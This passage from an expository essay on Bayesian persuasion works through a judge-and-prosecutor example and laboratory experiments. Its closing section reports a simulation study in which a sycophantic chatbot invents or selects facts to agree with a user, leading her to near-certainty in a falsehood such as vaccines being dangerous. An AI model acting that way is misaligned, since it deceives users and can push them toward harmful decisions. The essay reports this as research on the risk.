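Checking for lies doesn't help either if every report is true. Min and Ederer, however, would count half of the prosecutor's accusations as lies. In their model, the receiver has a lie detector that flags each false message with a known probability and never flags a true one.

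Suppose a detector catches one false accusation in four. If the prosecutor kept to his usual 30 innocent men, the detector would clear seven or eight of them, and the judge would be more than half sure that each of the remaining accused was guilty. That lets him accuse 40 innocent men instead. The detector clears ten, leaving 30 alongside the 30 guilty, so the judge convicts 60 and gets 70 verdicts right, as before. The prosecutor can make up for any detector that catches up to four false accusations in seven, and at that rate he has to accuse everybody.

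Once the prosecutor has no more innocent men to accuse, a more reliable lie detector helps the judge. If the detector is 80 percent reliable, accusing everyone would get him 44 convictions, but he can get about 47 by also calling some guilty men innocent. The detector exposes most of these men, so they are convicted anyway. It misses just enough of them that the judge can no longer trust the word "innocent", so she also convicts the few innocent men he describes truthfully. Min and Ederer call this counterintuitive lying. The judge still gets about 83 of 100 verdicts right, compared with 70 without the detector. Min and Ederer also find that if the sender's commitment binds him only some of the time, a better detector can leave the receiver worse off.

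### Putting a price on conviction

The judge could instead change her own incentives before the prosecutor designs his investigation. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) studies receivers who do this. Its example is a regulator deciding whether to keep a tax break that an industry's lobbyists want kept. Before she makes any promise, the prior and payoffs are the same as in the trial. If she publicly promises to abolish the tax break, she will lose some credibility by keeping it.

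Suppose each conviction damages the judge's credibility, which she counts as losing half a correct verdict. At a belief p that the defendant is guilty, her expected payoff is p − 0.5 from convicting and 1 − p from acquitting, so her threshold for convicting rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The prosecutor switches to an investigation that incriminates the 30 guilty men and only 10 innocent ones. The judge gets 90 verdicts right, but the 40 convictions reduce her payoff by 20, to 70.

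The same thing happens with any fixed cost. The prosecutor raises the judge's belief after the signal g only to the new threshold, where she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. She therefore does exactly as well as if she acquitted everyone, which would get 70 verdicts right at no cost. Innocent defendants are better off, since she convicts 10 of them instead of 30, but the cost she bears cancels her gain from the more accurate verdicts.

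A reward for acquitting helps the judge. Tsakas and colleagues show that if keeping her public promise also earns her some credibility, her payoff rises by exactly the value of that reward, however large the cost of breaking the promise. This result, which they consider very strong, is less surprising than it looks, because a judge who earned a reward for every acquittal could collect it by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence. The reward raises the minimum payoff she can guarantee herself, and the prosecutor still leaves her with no more than that minimum. Tsakas and colleagues also point out that rewards are harder to arrange than costs.

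Costs alone can help if the sender doesn't know what they will be. The regulator could ask for a legal opinion on whether she may keep the tax break, and arrange for it to arrive after the lobbyists have commissioned their report. Siding with the lobbyists will be costly if the lawyers say no and will cost nothing if they say yes.

Suppose that half the time, convicting carries a penalty for the judge equal to half the value of a correct verdict, and otherwise it carries none. If the prosecutor runs his usual investigation, she convicts only when there is no penalty, so he averages 30 convictions. If he runs the stricter one, she convicts in either case and he gets 40, so he chooses the stricter one. She then gets 90 verdicts right and bears penalties equivalent to 10 correct verdicts, which leaves her with a net 80. The prosecutor faces the same difficulty as when he couldn't tell lenient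 judges from strict ones, but here a single judge has arranged to be sometimes lenient and sometimes strict.

Tsakas and colleagues work out the best schemes of this kind. With two possible costs, the receiver should make the higher one as large as it can be without ruling out persuasion, which for the judge means a cost of one whole verdict, half the time. With any mixture of costs allowed, she should face no cost half the time and otherwise a cost drawn uniformly between zero and one verdict. Either scheme makes the prosecutor reveal everything.

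| Cost of each conviction, in correct verdicts | Judge's belief after g | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts | Total cost to her | What she is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.5, always | 0.75 | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 1, always | 1 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0 or 0.5, equally likely | 0.75 | 40 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 30 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
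| 0 half the time, otherwise anything up to 1 | 1 | 30 | 100 | 7.5 | 92.5 |

The last two schemes leave the prosecutor indifferent between revealing everything and running his old investigation, and Tsakas and colleagues assume that he then does what the judge prefers. If the chance of the high cost were 45 percent instead of 50, he would get 33 convictions from the old investigation and 30 from full disclosure, so he would return to the old one and the judge would be back at 70. The cruder scheme, with costs of 0 or 0.5, leaves a wide margin for error. All of these schemes require the judge to set up a real cost that she can't later waive, make sure the prosecutor knows the odds, and leave the size of the cost undecided until he has designed his investigation.

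### A promise to convict only when certain

The judge could get full disclosure without giving anything up if she could bind herself to a promise. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that if the receiver can commit as fully as the sender, and there is some action the sender likes least, full disclosure is always an equilibrium. This is because the receiver can commit to taking that action whenever the evidence leaves her in doubt.

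The judge could promise to acquit every man unless she was certain of his guilt. The shoe-size test would then get the prosecutor no convictions and a conclusive investigation would get him 30, so he would run the conclusive one and she would get all 100 verdicts right. Unlike the public commitment in the last section's table, this promise has no downside for her, because the investigation would leave her certain about every man and she would never have to acquit one she thought was probably guilty.

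The judge's promise is hard to keep if the prosecutor tests it. Suppose his investigation incriminates the 30 guilty men and three innocent ones, so that her belief after g is about 0.9. Her promise obliges her to acquit all 33, although she would be right ten times in eleven if she convicted them. If she has any discretion left, she will convict. The prosecutor foresees this, so he gets 33 convictions instead of 30. The same argument applies at every belief above 0.5, so he can then try 0.8 and 0.7, and he ends up with his usual investigation and 60 convictions.

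So the promise works only if something holds her to it when she would rather break it, just as the prosecutor's announcement works only if something stops him from rewriting his results. An appeal court that overturned every doubtful conviction would hold her to it, and so would a stubborn temperament. Against the same prosecutor, a judge known never to convict below a 0.9 probability of guilt, even for no good reason, would get about 97 out of 100 verdicts right, far more than the rational judge.

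The judge also has to know what evidence the prosecutor could have produced. If the best investigation available still leaves some doubt, a judge who insists on certainty acquits everyone and gets 70 of 100 cases right. She should instead promise to acquit unless he has run the best investigation available. But a prosecutor who wants a vague investigation has an incentive to tell her that nothing better exists.

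### Evidence of her own

The judge needs no promises if she has evidence that the prosecutor doesn't control. Suppose she can check each case herself, and her check is right 80 percent of the time, whether the man is guilty or innocent. Without any help from the prosecutor, it identifies 24 of the 30 guilty men and 14 of the 70 innocent ones as guilty. She convicts these 38 and gets 80 of the 100 verdicts right.

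If the prosecutor's message leaves the judge's belief in guilt between 0.2 and 0.8, she follows the result of the check. Below 0.2, she acquits even if the check points to guilt, and from 0.8 upwards she convicts even if it points to innocence. The prosecutor's average payoff therefore jumps at 0.2 and again at 0.8, and his best investigation leaves her with one of those two beliefs.

Among 300 defendants, of whom 90 are guilty, the prosecutor puts 40 guilty and 10 innocent ones in a strongly incriminated group. The judge convicts all 50, whatever her own check shows. The other 250 include 50 guilty defendants, and there she follows her check, which points to 40 of the guilty and 40 of the innocent. She convicts 130 defendants in all, about 43 percent. She is right in 240 of the 300 cases, or 80 percent, the same accuracy she would have had using only her check.

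The check cuts the prosecutor's maximum gain from persuasion from 60 convictions per 100 cases to about five, and raises the judge's minimum from 70 correct verdicts to 80. However, a better check does not always leave her better off.

| Accuracy of her check | Convictions, check alone | Correct verdicts, check alone | Convictions, with the prosecutor | Correct verdicts, with the prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
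| No check | 0 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 65 percent | 0 | 70 | 46 | 84 |
| 80 percent | 38 | 80 | 43 | 80 |
| 90 percent | 34 | 90 | 39 | 90 |

A check that is right 65 percent of the time is useless to the judge on its own, because it would point to more innocent men than guilty ones. She would ignore it and acquit everyone. But if her belief in guilt after g is only 0.5, a contrary result from the check would lead her to acquit. The prosecutor does best to raise that belief to 0.65, where she convicts whatever the check shows. To do this he has to incriminate fewer innocent men, so she reaches 84 correct verdicts out of 100, more than she would with an 80 percent check. Overriding the better check would take stronger evidence than he finds worthwhile, so he mostly lets it decide the verdict.

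The check can protect her in this way only if it can err in both directions. The alibi check in the previous section never cleared a guilty man, and it gained her nothing because the prosecutor responded by incriminating more innocent men.

She also has to know how accurate her check is, and its errors must be independent of the errors in his test. If the shoe-size test and her own test both went wrong for men with common shoe sizes, hers would often miss the errors she needed it to catch.

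### The threat of doing her own research

Most people don't have a check ready and would have to decide whether to look further. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková (2018) lets the receiver, after seeing the sender's message, buy as much further evidence as she likes at a price proportional to the uncertainty it removes. Matysková measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the receiver is certain and highest when she thinks the two states equally likely.

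Let c be what it would cost the judge, in correct verdicts, to settle a fifty-fifty question for certain. Matysková's formula then implies that she does no research once the odds of guilt, as she sees them, reach

2^(1/c) to 1

At lower odds, the judge may look further before convicting. If c is 1, the threshold is odds of two to one, or a two-thirds belief in guilt. The prosecutor's best investigation raises her belief to exactly that threshold, and she convicts without looking further.

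| Cost of settling a fifty-fifty question, in correct verdicts | Belief after g | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to consider | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 51 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 32 | 98 |

The judge never does any research in these cases. Matysková proves that this holds generally for costs of this kind: the sender can always supply, for free, whatever the receiver would have found out for herself, so he loses nothing by leaving her no reason to research. At a cost of 1, the threat of research alone brings the judge 15 more correct verdicts, even though she wouldn't research if the prosecutor were absent, because her prior of 0.3 is already low enough to acquit on.

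The judge's threat to do her own research works only if the prosecutor knows she can. If he thinks she can't and runs his usual investigation, a result of g leaves her belief in guilt at 0.5, and she has to do the research herself. At a research cost of 1, she would then end up with the equivalent of about 75 correct verdicts, net of that cost, instead of 85.

In a later version of the work, *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) ask how far this carries over. The possibility of research never helps the sender. It helps the receiver, or at least does her no harm, when there are two states and two actions, but it can hurt her in richer settings. In their example, the two sides agree about which way she should act but not about how far she should go. An adviser and an investor might agree that she should buy on good news and sell on bad, while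 he thinks she overreacts to both. He blurs his evidence so that she buys or sells moderately. If research becomes cheaper, evidence that used to leave her content with a moderate position may now lead her to do research, after which she may take an extreme one. He prevents this by telling her even less. She then does no research, makes more mistakes about whether to buy or sell, and is worse off than if research had stayed expensive. If the investor instead reacts too little, the adviser tells her everything, whatever her research costs.

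Matysková and Montes report a related result by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, in which the receiver can pay a fixed fee for one further test of fixed precision. The receiver may do better with a less precise test even with only two states and two actions, much as the judge does better with a 65 percent check than with an 80 percent one. Matysková and Montes attribute this to the test's rigidity, which the sender can exploit.

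### Rival senders

Courts let the other side present evidence too, rather than relying on the judge's own research. Suppose that a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also commission a public investigation, and that each side can add to what the other reveals but can't remove any of it.

The prosecutor's usual investigation no longer works, because the defence can defeat it as the hostile witness did in the previous section. If a further test proves just one of the 60 incriminated men guilty, the judge's belief that each of the other 59 is guilty falls below 0.5, and she acquits them. The prosecutor also has a reason to reveal more if the judge is unsure about men she acquits, because he could win some convictions by investigating them further. One side therefore gains by telling her more whenever she is uncertain. They stop only when she knows who is guilty, so she gets all 100 verdicts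 right.

This depends on the two lawyers wanting opposite things. If both wanted convictions, neither would have a reason to add to the shoe-size test, and she could be left with 70. It also depends on what evidence each can produce. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) conclude that, in general, competition can make senders reveal more or less. They identify the exact condition on the signals available to each sender under which competition never leaves the receiver less informed than collusion would, whatever the senders want. Roughly, each sender must be able to bring about, on his own, any outcome more informative than the one the others have produced. A defence lawyer who can't afford an expert witness doesn't meet this condition.

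Unlike lawyers in a trial, sellers who compete for a customer each have their own product to describe. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models this case with identical senders who each decide how much to reveal about the quality of their own proposals. It shows that each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the receiver deals with only one sender, but she chooses him after all the senders have committed to their signals. If the senders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, she gets the whole benefit of the information in every equilibrium.

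The idea has some experimental support. Wu and Ye's experiment *Competition in Persuasion* (which shares its title with Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper) compared a single sender with two rivals who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Together, the rivals revealed more than the single sender.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies the idea to AI providers, treating their models as rival senders who all commit at the same time. The paper assumes that some weighted average of the models' interests matches the user's, though no single model has to share them. The assumption would hold for a car buyer who cares about both safety and price if one model favoured safe cars and another favoured cheap ones. It would fail if every provider wanted her to spend as much as possible, because no average of those aims would match her interest in a good deal.

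Competition between senders requires less of the receiver than the other defences do, because the senders monitor one another. But she has to hear from all of them, and she can't create a rival with the opposite interest if none exists.

### Bargaining over the investigation

In the basic model, the prosecutor announces his investigation and the judge can only accept or reject it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that this gives him two advantages that economists had treated as one: he knows, or can find out, something she doesn't, and he makes the only proposal. They attribute most of his leverage to the second advantage, which he may lose if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. The receiver can then refuse to listen until the sender offers her a better signal.

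Suppose the prosecutor and the judge consider investigations that incriminate all 30 guilty men and x innocent ones. If the judge refuses an investigation, she acquits everyone. Compared with that outcome, an investigation gives him 30 + x more convictions and her 30 − x more correct verdicts. His usual investigation sets x at 30, so she gains nothing.

One standard answer to what two bargainers should agree on is John Nash's, which Lin and colleagues also use. It picks the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Here the product is

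(30 + x)(30 − x) = 900 − x²

which is largest when x is 0. The fair bargain, in Nash's sense, is full disclosure, with 30 convictions for him and 30 more correct verdicts for her. She would ask for the same thing if she could make the only proposal, since she wants the truth and he would rather have 30 convictions than none.

The judge's threat to ignore the prosecutor is credible when he offers his usual investigation, because she gets just as many verdicts right without it. If he incriminates 29 innocent men per 100 defendants instead of 30, ignoring him would mean one fewer correct verdict, so a judge who will never see him again should accept the investigation. In a long series of cases she may do better to ignore him, because each time that loses her one correct verdict per 100 defendants and loses him 59 convictions.

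She can bargain like this only if she knows what he wants and sees the terms of his investigation while he can still change them. Lin and colleagues expect receivers to bargain when they know the sender's rewards and he cannot fix his offer in advance. She cannot negotiate with a prosecutor who has already committed to one investigation for all future cases. A sender who deals separately with thousands of receivers is also in a stronger position than the prosecutor, because he loses very little if one of them refuses to listen.

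## Laboratory experiments with people

The judge and prosecutor in the last section work out the odds without effort or error. Several economists have tested whether people do the same by replacing the crime with a coloured ball or card and paying participants based on their decisions.

### A game with three balls

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego ran the most extensive of these tests in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022). A computer draws one ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guesses its colour and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 whenever she guesses red, whatever the colour. The game has the same structure as the trial example, with red in place of guilty, a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 0.5. A fully committed sender does best to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. Hearing "red" then raises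 the receiver's belief that the ball is red to exactly 0.5, and she hears it two-thirds of the time.

The game has three stages. In the first, the sender uses sliders to set how often he will send each message for each colour of ball, and the receiver sees his settings. In the second, he learns the ball's colour and may secretly change his settings for that colour. In the third, the receiver says what she would guess after each message she could get. The message comes from the announced settings with a fixed probability, which both players know, and otherwise from the secret ones. This probability, the degree of commitment, is 20, 80 or 100 percent. At 100 percent there is no second stage.

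The experimenters also varied what the sender could say. Under the unverifiable rule, he could send "red", "blue" or a blank message for any ball. Under the verifiable rule, he could only name the true colour or send a blank. Three degrees of commitment and two rules make six versions of the game, and each participant played only one. The 384 participants were New York University undergraduates. Each kept one role for 25 paid rounds, met a new partner in each round and earned about $37 on average, including $10 for turning up. Fréchette and colleagues analysed the last ten rounds, when people had had time to learn.

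### What commitment did to the evidence

Theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects under the two rules. Without commitment, an unverifiable message is cheap talk and the receiver learns nothing from it, so more commitment should increase what she learns. Verifiable messages unravel without commitment and she learns everything, so more commitment should reduce what she learns by letting the sender hide good news. For example, he can commit to sending a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, so that a blank leaves her belief that the ball is red at 0.5. With full commitment, the receiver should get the same amount of information under both rules.

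The experimenters measured information by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make from the sender's messages. The correlation is 1 if she would always guess correctly and 0 if the messages don't help her guess. The sender's best signal under full commitment gives a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | | 20 percent commitment | 80 percent | 100 percent |
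|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | Predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, greater commitment increased how much receivers could learn under the unverifiable rule and reduced it under the verifiable one. The increase was about two-thirds of the predicted size, and the reduction only about a quarter. At full commitment, receivers could learn far more under the verifiable rule, although theory predicts that the rule shouldn't matter there.

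The same senders also behaved differently before and after they learned the colour. At 80 percent commitment under the unverifiable rule, their announced settings had an informativeness of 0.43 and their secret ones 0.02, because senders who learned that the ball was blue said "red" more often than they had announced. Under the verifiable rule, the figures were 0.83 and 0.99, because many senders who had promised to hide some red balls showed them when they came up.

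Receivers took into account how likely the message was to come from the sender's announced settings. When that chance was only 20 percent, their guesses hardly depended on what the settings implied. Under full commitment, they guessed red more often the more strongly the settings supported it. This is vigilance about the source in Sperber and colleagues' sense, and it worked, but the experimenters had told the receivers exactly how free the sender was to depart from the settings.

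### Commitment blindness

To find out why commitment changed less than it should, Fréchette and colleagues grouped similar strategies among the senders' choices at 80 percent commitment. Under the unverifiable rule, 46 percent of the choices were close to the theory's best strategy. In another 30 percent, the sender said "red" whatever the ball's colour, both in public and in secret. That makes sense for a sender who can't bind himself, but once he announces it, the receiver has reason to ignore the message. Under the verifiable rule, senders showed every red ball and sent a blank for every blue one in 33 percent of the choices, which reveals the colour every time.

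They call this commitment blindness, meaning that the sender acts under commitment as if he had none. It makes senders less informative under one rule and more informative under the other, so it can account for the gap between the rules at full commitment. Aversion to lying can't, because a sender who hated lying would be informative under both rules. A statistical model that allowed for these groups and for random mistakes reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap. A typical sender's choices fell in the same group more than 80 percent of the time.

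The experiment can't show what causes the blindness. Those senders may have misunderstood commitment or misjudged how receivers would react to it. They may also have decided what to do in the second stage and then copied that into the first, or found the first stage harder.

Under the unverifiable rule, a commitment-blind sender earns almost nothing. The receiver is no worse off than if he had found the sender's best signal, since she can guess blue every time and be right two times in three. Under the verifiable rule, he tells her everything, which leaves her much better off than the sender's best signal would.

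### How much evidence receivers wanted

In theory, the receiver follows the sender as soon as her belief reaches 0.5. The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, by Fréchette and colleagues, reports a simpler version of the experiment with full commitment, no blank message and 70 new participants. Receivers guessed red only 57 percent of the time when the evidence put the chance of red above one-half, and 11 percent of the time when it put the chance below one-half. The wording of the message also influenced them, although a sender was free to use "red" to mean blue and "blue" to mean red. When the chance of red was one-half or more, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 percent if it was "blue". A few guessed blue even when the evidence proved that the ball was red.

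Most of the receivers were still consistent. Nearly half always behaved as if they had a personal threshold, guessing red above it and blue below it, and almost nine in ten did so for more than 80 percent of their guesses. But the thresholds differed widely, and only about a quarter of the receivers came within five percentage points of the correct one. Some of the rest wanted more evidence than they needed, and others accepted less. In the version of the main game closest to cheap talk, with unverifiable messages and 20 percent commitment, everyone who departed from the correct threshold was too trusting.

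These receivers changed the sender's best strategy. Fréchette and colleagues estimated that a fully committed sender with unverifiable messages would have earned most with an informativeness of 0.60 instead of 0.50. That means saying "red" for about 37 percent of blue balls instead of half, which raises a perfect receiver's belief to about 0.57. Under the verifiable rule, the sender's best informativeness was 0.75, which raises the belief to about 0.71. A sender still earned more by hiding some of the truth than by telling all of it, which is the theory's main conclusion. Judged against these optimal levels, senders chose a roughly optimal signal 44 percent of the time in the main game with full commitment and unverifiable messages, and 63.5 percent of the time in the simpler game.

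A receiver who demands too much evidence loses out whenever she turns down a message she should have followed. The sender doesn't know which receiver he will meet, so he gives everyone the better evidence he needs to persuade the sceptics. In this game, each sceptic therefore bears the whole loss from her own caution but shares the benefit with the other receivers.

The supplement also reports a test of whether senders give more evidence to a receiver who is harder to persuade. For 72 further participants, the experimenters cut the reward for correctly guessing red to 67 cents and left the reward for correctly guessing blue at $2, which raised the threshold to 0.75. To keep the sender's expected earnings the same, they paid him $3 for a guess of red. He should now say "red" for only one blue ball in six. The experimenters measured the gap between the average belief a perfect receiver would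 hold when the ball was red and when it was blue. The gap was 0.30 in the ordinary game, against a predicted 0.25, and 0.42 in the harder one, against a predicted 0.63. Senders gave more evidence in the harder game, but the increase was only about a third as large as predicted. A significant minority chose a signal that would have worked at the old threshold but couldn't persuade a perfect receiver at the new one.

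### Cards and envelopes

*Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (Nguyen, 2017) uses cards and envelopes to make the sender's task easier to picture. The sender gets two red cards and three blue ones and puts each card into a red or a blue envelope. A computer picks one of the five envelopes. The receiver sees the colour of the chosen envelope and how the sender filled all five, then guesses the colour of the card inside. The receiver earns a point for a correct guess, and the sender earns one if the receiver guesses red.

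By the usual reasoning, the sender should put both red cards and two of the three blue ones in red envelopes. Four envelopes in five are then red, and a red one leaves the receiver's belief at 0.5. But if she guesses red less than three times in four at even odds, he does better to put only one blue card in a red envelope. A red envelope then leaves her two-thirds sure that the card is red, so she guesses red whenever she sees one, which is 60 percent of the time. According to Lu (2017), who discussed the paper at a workshop, receivers guessed red about 60 percent of the time at even odds. Putting two blue cards in red envelopes would therefore have won the sender only 48 percent of rounds, so his best choice was to put one there.

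Receivers behaved as the theory predicts in 91 percent of rounds, but senders needed practice. In a pilot with 60 people and 16 paid rounds, Nguyen found that senders' choices looked random. In the main run, 84 people played 80 paid rounds, and senders chose among only four arrangements and could see what each had earned on average. They chose the best one about a third of the time at first and about 70 percent by the end. Lu reports that about half of the senders settled on the best arrangement, a quarter settled on another, and a quarter never settled.

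The main run shows that people can learn to persuade in this way when someone gives them the menu and keeps score. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would think of the method themselves, and the pilot suggests that most wouldn't think of it quickly.

In Pak Hung Au and King King Li's 2018 experiment, senders chose the receiver's posteriors directly, so she had no updating to do. Fréchette and colleagues report in the 2019 version of their paper that receivers in this experiment still sided with the sender only about 50 percent of the time at even odds. Receivers' reluctance at the threshold therefore can't be due only to trouble with Bayes' rule. Some may have wanted to punish a sender who left them with a coin toss, a motive that Lu also mentions in connection with Nguyen's receivers. Indifferent people may also just choose either way. The assumption that the judge convicts at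 exactly 0.5 fails in practice, so a sender has to raise the receiver's belief somewhat above that point.

Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), in *Incentives or Persuasion*, compared a sender who chooses the receiver's information with one who offers her money. In theory the two problems are parallel, but in the laboratory senders did better by persuading than by paying. According to Fréchette and colleagues, the senders' average strategy was close to the theory's, but the design had built part of the best strategy into the task, so this is weaker evidence than Nguyen's that people can find it. The more interesting result is that receivers demanded a better deal when the sender offered money than when he chose their information.

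### Senders who lie less than they could

Min and Ederer's theory of lie detection, described in the previous section, predicts that a sender will make up for a moderately good detector by lying more. Samad and Rentschler tested this in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking* with 240 students at Utah State University. They used the urn with one red ball and two blue ones, and a device that flagged false messages with a probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent. In theory, the sender should falsely say "red" for half of the blue balls when there is no detection, for two thirds of them at 25 percent, and for all of them at 50 percent, where the receiver should be no better off than with no device.

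But the senders lied about as often however accurate the device was, so fact-checking helped the receivers. Samad and Rentschler suggest that senders dislike lying, are less sophisticated than the theory assumes, or don't expect receivers to reason correctly. The experiment isn't an exact test of the theory because, as they describe the game, the sender sees the ball before he commits to a rule, whereas in the theory he commits first.

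In Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, senders recorded true and false video messages about news events. They wrongly expected people to find their true messages more believable. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade, even if they were paid to lie, but most lied when persuasion wasn't the task. The senders' false belief thus partly protects receivers in such experiments, and a sender who kept records of what worked might correct it.

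### Receivers who misapply Bayes' rule

Receivers can reason imperfectly in ways other than demanding too much evidence at the threshold. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that the concave-closure method still finds the sender's best signal for a large class of faulty updating rules. Roughly, these are the rules under which the receiver's prior and the correct posterior determine the belief she will actually hold. The sender draws the same graph as before, but for each correct posterior he plots his payoff at the belief she will actually hold.

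Suppose the judge is conservative and moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. To raise her belief to 0.5, the prosecutor has to produce evidence that would take a judge who updates correctly to 0.7. He can then incriminate only about 13 innocent men along with the 30 guilty.

Other errors concern the base rate, meaning how common guilt is to begin with. A rule from the economist David Grether, simplified a little, describes them:

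odds of guilt after g = [P(g | guilty) / P(g | innocent)] × (prior odds of guilt)^α

When α = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The judge gives the base rate too little weight when α is below 1 and too much when it is above 1.

| Judge's error | Innocent men incriminated | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Moves halfway to the correct posterior | 13 | 43 | 87 |
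| Overweights the base rate (α = 1.5) | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Neglects the base rate (α = 0.5) | 46 | 76 | 54 |

The two errors that make the judge slow to convict help her only if the prosecutor knows about them, because he then has to send better evidence. If he ran his usual investigation, the conservative judge would acquit everyone and get 70 verdicts right. Neglecting the base rate leaves the judge worse off than if she had ignored the prosecutor, which can't happen to a judge who reasons correctly.

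Repetition makes base-rate neglect worse. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) analyses a sender who can release his evidence in two steps. He gains by doing so against a receiver who neglects the base rate, and loses against one who overweights it. Under the formula, the judge's belief after the first report becomes the base rate for the second, and she underweights it again. With α = 0.5, even an uninformative first report would let the sender incriminate about 57 innocent men at the second step instead of 46.

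In the ball games, Fréchette and colleagues judged receivers too sceptical overall when messages were unverifiable and the sender's commitment was strong. This kind of error protects receivers from being steered. Some receivers were too trusting when commitment was weak and a message deserved little trust.

### Evidence that nobody shows them

In all these ball and card games, the receiver saw the sender's signal on a screen and knew what he wanted. The state was one of two colours, and a wrong guess cost her at most $2. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls the evidence from outside the laboratory "quite sparse" and proposes a way to test for Bayesian persuasion in ordinary data without knowing the sender's preferences. Experiments on disclosure, where the receiver has to work out for herself what silence means, are a better source on what people do when no one shows them the rule.

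People tend to be bad at accounting for information they aren't shown. In a disclosure experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, as Fréchette and colleagues summarise it, receivers were not sceptical enough of senders who gave no information, and senders responded by withholding more than theory predicts. Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) reports a related mistake. Participants had to estimate an average from a selected set of signals, and a substantial share simply averaged the signals they saw. Many didn't seem to think of the missing signals at all.

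*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which a researcher who wants an evaluator's approval can use private information to choose a favourable sample. The researchers behaved as theory predicts, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example of five used-car sellers makes this mistake. She treats a missing certificate as no news and offers £3,000, the average value of all five cars, for any car without one. The owners of the £4,000 and £5,000 cars show their certificates, and the other three don't. Those three cars are worth £2,000 on average, so she overpays by an average of £1,000.

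Fréchette and colleagues found no sign of this mistake in their own game. Under full commitment, receivers reacted to a blank message much as they did to the word "red" when it carried the same evidence. But the receivers' screens showed how often the sender would send a blank message for each colour, so they did not need to think about why he might be silent.

Alan Mathios found that before American law required nutrition labels on salad dressings, the low-fat dressings carried them but a range of high-fat ones did not. Sales of the fattest dressings fell after the law took effect, which suggests that shoppers had not fully treated a missing label as a sign of high fat. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied a similar rule that made restaurants display hygiene grades. After it took effect, customers responded more to hygiene, restaurants' scores rose, and fewer people went to hospital with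 food-borne illness.

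## Simulated reasoners and language models as sender and receiver

Receivers in laboratory experiments did worse because they misjudged evidence and overlooked evidence that nobody showed them. A simulation can remove the misjudgment and still let the receiver overlook missing evidence, because the programmer can write a receiver who always reasons correctly and then decide what she knows about her source. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a receiver talking with a chatbot that tends to agree with her, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people often rate agreeable replies highly.

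### A chatbot that looks for agreement

The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are dangerous. The claim is false, but she starts out 50 percent sure of it. In each round she first voices an opinion, which the program draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure of the claim, she asserts it 70 percent of the time. The chatbot then privately sees two new facts, such as news headlines. Each has a 2/5 chance of supporting the claim and a 3/5 chance of counting against it. If the claim were true, these chances would be reversed. The chatbot reports one of them, and the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

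The chatbot has a fixed probability, called the agreement rate, of giving the reply that will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues tried eleven agreement rates from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted a conversation as a failure if the user ever became 99 percent sure of the falsehood, which they treat as the point where she might do something dangerous, such as cancelling a vaccination. They chose these settings as plausible values and report that changing them shifts all the failure rates without changing the pattern. They cite an estimate that leading models have an agreement rate of 50 to 70 percent.

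The simplest user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each supporting fact multiplies her odds on the claim by 1.5, and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she has to hear 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones to reach 99 to 1. If the chatbot is impartial, her chance of ever hearing 12 more is (2/3)^12, or about 1 in 130.

### Invented facts and selected facts

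Chandra and colleagues first let the agreeable chatbot make facts up. The failure rate rose with the agreement rate. It was significantly above the impartial chatbot's at an agreement rate of 0.1 and reached 50 percent at a rate of 1. At that point the chatbot's replies depend only on what the user says, so she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

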